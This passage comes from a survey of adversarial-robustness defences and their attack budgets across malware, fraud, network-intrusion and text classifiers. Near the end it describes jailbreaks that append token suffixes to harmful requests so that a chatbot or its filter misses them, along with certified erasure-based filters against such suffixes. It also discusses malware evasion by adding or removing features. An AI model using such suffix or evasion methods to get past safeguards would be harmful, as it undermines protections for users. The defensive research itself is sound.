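If attackers cannot use perturbations larger than 8/255, the detector lowers their success rate from 47% to 42%, so B is 4.7. If they can use perturbations up to 32/255 but must choose one size for all images, the detector lowers their success rate from 99% to 42%, so B is about 57. The table shows the share of inputs that must be attacked before the detector is worth using.

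| Cost of rejecting a clean image | Attacks up to 8/255 | Attacks up to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong label | 52% | 8% |
| A tenth of a wrong label | 10% | 0.9% |

A detector that mainly catches large changes is therefore a poor addition if attackers must keep their changes small. It can be worthwhile if they can make large ones, especially if a person can check the rejected images with little effort.

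## Studies on malware, network traffic and text

A norm suits image attacks reasonably well, because a picture usually keeps its meaning when every colour value changes only slightly. Someone who alters a program, a network connection or a message must instead ensure that it still works. Suppose a malware detector records which of several thousand features an Android app has, such as the permissions it requests. Deleting the permission to send text messages changes one value, the smallest possible change in the L0 norm, but it disables malware that makes money by sending them. Adding a thousand unused strings is a change a thousand times larger in the same norm, yet it takes the attacker almost no effort.

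Attacks designed for images can produce inputs that could not exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, notes that the one-step attack FGSM gives values between 0 and 1 to traffic features that can only be 0 or 1. Traffic features also depend on one another. An attacker who sends more packets also changes the total number of bytes and the average time between packets, so changing each feature separately may produce a combination of values that no real connection could have.

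### Budgets measured in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the norm with the attacker's costs. One of their examples is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It makes little sense to ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but the switch does have a price. Write c(x, x′) for the total price of turning input x into x′. An attacker with a cost budget ε looks for any affordable change that makes the classifier F wrong:

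$$F(x')\neq y \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\epsilon$$

Prices can differ between features, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it.

A single cost budget still treats every attack as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore also define a utility budget. If a successful attack on x earns g(x), and the attacker wants a profit of at least τ, the condition becomes

$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

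An attacker who requires a profit of $50 can spend up to $1,950 on a fraud worth $2,000, but only up to $150 on one worth $200. The budget varies by input, as in the per-image training methods, but here it depends on the attacker's potential gain, not the distance to the decision boundary.

An attack's success rate depends on which of these budgets applies. Kireev and colleagues attacked three types of undefended model with a search that repeatedly picks the change giving the most progress for its cost. On a Twitter bot-detection dataset, the attack succeeded on 80% of correctly classified accounts with a budget of $1,000 and on 87% with unlimited money. When the attack had to be profitable, it succeeded on only 22%, because most disguises cost more than the bot was worth. Under the same condition, it succeeded on 56% of card transactions.

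The simplest defence is to remove every feature that the attacker can change. The table shows what this costs in accuracy.

| Dataset | All features | Without changeable features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot (bot accounts) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEECIS (card fraud) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (loan defaults) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

This defence is budget-agnostic because the classifier does not use the features an attacker can change, so a larger budget does not help. However, the defender must identify every changeable feature correctly. On the Twitter data, the defence barely reduces accuracy, so Kireev and colleagues did not test any other defence there. On the other two datasets, it reduces accuracy by 7 and 12 points, which leaves room for adversarial training to do better.

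They adapted PGD training to costs by projecting each change back into the set allowed by the attacker's budget. Against attackers with the same kind of objective, the trained models behaved like the image specialists, in that attacks had substantial success only when the attacker spent more than the training budget. An attacker who could spend 1,000 made high profits against a model trained for a budget of 10.

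Assuming the wrong attacker objective did more damage. On HomeCredit, training at a single cost budget barely helped against profit-seeking attackers, and at a budget of 4,000 it let them earn more than they could from an undefended model. A single budget suits loans of very different sizes poorly, because an applicant for a large loan can afford to exceed any modest budget. Training with utility budgets helped against both kinds of attacker. Even when it protected only applications worth more than a million, it cut the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

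Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must estimate the attacker's budget, gains and what the attacker pays to make changes. Underestimating what the attacker pays is safer than overestimating it, because a model that resists an attacker who can make changes cheaply also resists one who pays more for the same changes. However, the model may lose accuracy unnecessarily.

### Classifiers that ignore added content

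Malware authors can often add material to a program much more easily than they can remove it, and such additions can make the program look less suspicious to many detectors. For example, a detector might add up a weight for each feature it finds and flag any app that scores at least 4. A malicious app with four suspicious features, weighted 3, 2, 2 and 1, scores 8. If features common in harmless apps have weights of −0.5, the attacker can add ten of them to lower the score to 3 and evade detection.

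A monotone classifier rules this out. Its score f may rise but never fall when someone adds features:

$$f(S\cup o)\ge f(S)$$

S is the set of features in the original program and o is any set of additions. In the example, the designer would forbid negative weights, and the app would keep a score of at least 8 whatever the attacker added. The guarantee holds for any number of added strings, even if the attacker knows every weight. The designer sets no ε, noise level or threshold that limits the size of the additions, so the defence has no implicit budget for this type of change.

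The features must also be monotone, meaning that additions can never lower them. A count of suspicious function calls is monotone, but the share of calls that are suspicious is not, because an attacker can lower it by adding harmless calls. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector. A designer can restrict any classifier to features that are hard to change, or combine a monotone classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. Kireev and colleagues used the first option, defence by removal, as a baseline.

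The same work proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one if its features are suitably processed first, so requiring monotonicity doesn't rule out any robust detector in principle. The proof is of limited practical help because the right processing could be as hard to find as the robust classifier itself. The proposed system, ERDALT, is designed to learn the processing and the monotone classifier together.

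### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

Adding a feature to an input can never lower the maliciousness score that a monotone classifier gives it. Suppose a messaging app and a malicious app both send text messages. An ordinary classifier can label the messaging app as benign because it also contains a contact list and a keyboard, but a monotone classifier cannot lower the app's score because of those features.

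In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) tested a monotone classifier on more than a million executable files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. In a test that respected the order in which files appeared, the classifier detected 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier using unrestricted features.

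Monotone classifiers seem to lose less accuracy on an easier dataset of PDF files. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that they averaged 99% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary neural network. But the difference in false alarms could matter more to users. The neural network wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless files, while the monotone classifiers flagged up to 2%. The paper mainly proposes a budget-specific alternative, which trains a neural network against a limited number of changes to the branches of a PDF's internal structure.

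Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, argue that earlier monotone detectors lost accuracy partly because they used a fixed vocabulary. A typical Android detector uses about 10,000 strings from its training data and ignores all others. In the study's data, that vocabulary covers a median of only 27% of an app's strings in the test period. An ordinary detector can make up for some of this by using evidence that an app is benign, which a monotone detector cannot do.

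Their detector, MalSets, reads every string. It works in three steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder converts each string into a list of numbers, and a small network φ turns that list into scores on a number of channels.
2. For each channel, the system keeps only the highest score that any string received.
3. A final layer adds up the channel scores with weights that cannot be negative.

Suppose there are two channels, with weights of 2 and 1. One string scores 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.2 and 0.7. The highest scores in each channel are 0.9 and 0.7, so the weighted total is 2.5. Adding a harmless string that scores 0.1 and 0.3 doesn't change the total. An ordinary neural network instead adds the contributions of all the features in its first layer, where harmless features can cancel malicious ones.

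Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on Android apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They tested it on 30 months of later apps from Google Play. Five kinds of attacker could each add up to 100 code fragments taken from harmless apps, and the strongest knew the whole model. None of them evaded MalSets. The theorem guarantees this result for additions, so the experiment mainly confirms that the system meets the theorem's conditions.

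Accuracy is the more informative result. MalSets had the highest F1 score of all the detectors under attack. The F1 score combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. Herzog and colleagues describe MalSets's performance without attacks as state of the art. They also write that, of the detectors that no rival beats both with and without attacks, only MalSets is never evaded. This wording suggests that at least one evadable detector did better on unattacked apps, so monotonicity may still slightly reduce accuracy on those apps.

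### Attacks that remove or replace content

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can remove features. In the example with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, removing the features worth 3 and 2 lowers the score from 8 to 3, and the app evades detection. In the MalSets example, removing the string that scored 0.9 lowers the total from 2.5 to 1.1. An attacker may be able to hide a feature without losing the behaviour behind it, for instance by encrypting text or renaming components. Renaming removes one feature and adds another, so the guarantee does not cover it either. Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible on Android but exclude both from their threat model. They note that evasion of detectors for Windows programs and PDFs also involves packing, renaming and deletion.

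A defender can extend the guarantee by setting a budget for removals. With non-negative weights, the worst removal of k features takes away the k largest weights, and additions can only raise the remaining score. The app in the example keeps a score of at least 5 after any single removal, which is above the threshold of 4, so an attack that removes or replaces only one feature fails however many it adds, but one that removes two can succeed. This defence is hybrid because it is budget-agnostic for additions and budget-specific for removals. Its weakness is the choice of k, since one simple tool might encrypt every string in a program at once.

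A classifier can also examine what a program does when it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to execution logs, so that new lines in the log can never lower the estimated probability that a file is malicious. Harmless-looking activity then cannot hide an earlier malicious action. Encrypting a string in the file would also help the attacker less, because the program still has to perform the action. But the attacker might find a different sequence of actions with the same effect, which is again a form of replacement.

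### Network traffic

An intrusion detector classifies network connections as normal or as some type of attack. *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) combines adversarial training, which handles specific attacks, with training on inputs that contain random Gaussian noise, which is meant to give some protection against perturbations in any direction. Compared with an undefended detector, the hybrid defence raised accuracy from 26.5% to 96.6% under FGSM and from 49.6% to 89.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

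These figures come from the two attacks that the defence was designed to resist, and the image experiments showed that FGSM is a weak test. The settings for attack size and confidence ranged only from 0.0001 to 0.0009. If the features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest setting is about a thirty-fifth of the usual image budget of 8/255. Adding one packet to a count that can reach 1,000 would change that feature by 0.001, so the attacker could not add even one. Strong results at such sizes are weak evidence that the defence would work on real traffic, where an attacker can easily send many more packets.

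Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, offers a certificate instead. Li sorts traffic features by who controls them. The attacker directly sets some, such as the destination port and the sizes of outgoing packets. The attacker affects others only indirectly, such as the average time between packets in both directions, and the remote server determines the rest. Li applies randomized smoothing, adding noise only to the features the attacker sets directly. The classifiers are two 8-billion-parameter language models that read the features as text.

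The certificate covers changes of bounded L2 norm, but Li's threat model bounds the L-infinity norm, with budgets of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. If the attacker controls n features and can move each by up to ε, the L2 norm of the change can reach ε√n. The table gives the radius a certificate needs to cover each budget. The last column shows, for each language model, the share of inputs that were both correctly classified and certified at the smallest budget with a noise level σ of 0.25.

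| Dataset | Controlled features | Radius for 0.05 | Radius for 0.15 | Radius for 0.30 | Certified at 0.05 (LLaMA3 / Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 69% / 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 65% / 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 66% / 65% |

Smoothing works better on these datasets than on images because the attacker controls few values. Covering an L-infinity budget requires an L2 radius about 4 or 5 times the budget, compared with 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The models still need suitable training. On RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy at the smallest budget was only 3% to 4% until Li doubled the number of noisy copies in the training data.

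The certificates do not cover the whole threat model, as Li warns. Each one uses 200 noisy copies, which limits the radius to about 0.46 when σ is 0.25, so that setting certifies nothing at budgets of 0.15 or 0.30. Raising σ to 1 lifts the limit to about 1.83, so σ acts as an implicit budget, as it does with images. With σ at 1, Qwen3 reaches a median radius of 1.83 with no errors on HIKARI-2021, enough to cover a budget of 0.30 for at least half the inputs. On CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3's median radius is 0.96, which falls short of the 1.12 needed.

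Restricting the noise to the features an attacker can change helps less than Li's main comparison suggests. At a radius of 0.05 on CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 certified 76% of inputs with restricted noise and 4% with noise on every feature, but Li had trained that model only for restricted noise. A model trained with noise on every feature certified 57% with that noise. On HIKARI-2021, the same change in training raised the share certified with noise on every feature to 99%, compared with 82% for restricted noise.

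The larger difficulty is that the certificate is valid only if the features it does not cover stay fixed. An attacker who sends extra packets directly changes the packet count, which the certificate covers, but also shifts the average time between packets, which it does not cover on CIC-IDS-2018. A real change to the traffic can therefore fall outside the guarantee even when every feature the attacker directly controls stays within the radius.

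### An ensemble that changes with every query

A detector can also be designed to confuse attackers who learn about it through queries. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train ten classifiers on different subsets of the features and use a random third of them for each prediction. They do not assume a budget. The attacker they consider sees only the predicted labels and searches for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, so one misleading label can send the search in the wrong direction.

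| Defence | Accuracy on clean data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Ensemble without random selection | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

The test was not adaptive, because the attack, which dates from 2010, treats every answer as reliable. An attacker who knows that the answers are random can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If a single answer is right 80% of the time, the majority of nine is right 98% of the time, so the attacker can recover most of the lost accuracy with nine times as many queries. Needing that many queries could still deter an attacker if the system limits them.

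Randomness contributed only about 3 points of the improvement. Most of the improvement remained when all ten classifiers voted every time, but an attack adapted to how the designers chose the features might do better against that fixed system. The experiment also used 600 artificial points with ten features each, not fraud records or network traffic, so it gives little indication of how the ensemble would perform in use.

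### Word substitutions in text

Hou and Liu also tested TCN, their network that takes the budget as an extra input, on AG News, a standard set of news articles sorted by topic. The classifier was BERT, an older language model, and the attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. The budget limits the distance between the numerical representations of a word and its replacement. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best result among these networks in bold.

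| Attack threshold | Trained without attacks | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 0.9 | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.2 | **94.5** | 94.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| 0.1 | 82.0 | 87.0 | **87.1** | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| 0.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | **53.1** |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 29.6 | **33.9** | 31.5 |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 15.7 | **23.5** | 20.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 14.7 | **23.3** | 19.8 |

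Hou and Liu conclude that TCN performs better overall, but it leads only at a threshold of 0.3. The specialist trained at 0.9 does better at every larger threshold, scoring 23.3% to TCN's 19.8% under the strongest attack. The specialist's average over the six rows is also slightly higher, at 51.3% compared with 50.8%.

Training with a budget as large as 0.9 reduces the specialist's clean accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with the undefended network, whereas training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reduced it by 11 points. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's threshold would therefore have little reason to use a hybrid network instead of this specialist, the strongest one. But even this specialist mislabels more than three-quarters of the articles under the strongest attack, so none of these networks is robust to liberal word substitution.

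### Budgets counted in tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some attacks on chatbots append a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the model, or a filter in front of it, no longer treats the request as harmful. The number of added tokens is a natural budget for such attacks.

A defender can certify a filter against this budget by erasing tokens. To withstand suffixes of up to 20 tokens, for example, the filter checks the whole message, then the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the message if any of these 21 versions looks harmful. If an attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one version is the original request, so the filter blocks every request it would have blocked without the suffix. This guarantee holds whichever tokens the attacker chose, but it doesn't cover suffixes longer than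 20 tokens.

The certificate is only as good as the filter is on ordinary requests, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each version of a harmless message had an independent 1% chance of looking harmful, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless messages. The real figure should be lower because the versions are similar.

The number of checks depends much more on where the attacker can add tokens than on how many they can add. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the filter must try every possible combination of erasures. For a message of 100 tokens and an attacker who adds up to three, that means 166,751 checks, compared with four if the attacker can add them only at the end.

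For suffixes, the defender can drop the budget and check every beginning of the message, which takes 100 checks for a message of 100 tokens. Adding text at the end can then never turn a blocked message into an accepted one, just as adding features to a flagged app never clears it in a monotone malware detector. The defence shares that detector's drawback, because later words can no longer clear an innocent message. A filter that flags "How do I kill" would block the question "How do I kill a Python process?"

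Adversarial training can also use a token budget. The trainer appends attack suffixes up to a chosen length to a request and trains the model to refuse it anyway. Training doesn't cover suffixes beyond that length, so claiming protection against them requires a budget curve that extends past the training length, with a new attack at each length.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Attackers exploit deployed detectors by adding content. Microsoft writes that attackers "routinely" add clean features to malware to mislead detection models, and recommends monotone models for this reason. Herzog and colleagues cite a study in which Liang and others evaded the phishing-page classifier then running in the Chrome browser by inserting features associated with legitimate pages.

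The measurements of the defences come from stored data. Incer and colleagues used real files in the order they appeared, and Herzog and colleagues replayed several years of real apps, so their accuracy figures are more realistic than those from a random split. But the attacks on MalSets were simulated from precomputed lists of added features, and the simulated attackers could not switch to removing content when additions failed. Kireev and colleagues likewise estimated what attackers would pay and earn rather than observing it. A live trial would have to record how attackers change their methods after a monotone detector goes into service, since they would then have a strong incentive to hide malicious features instead of adding harmless ones.
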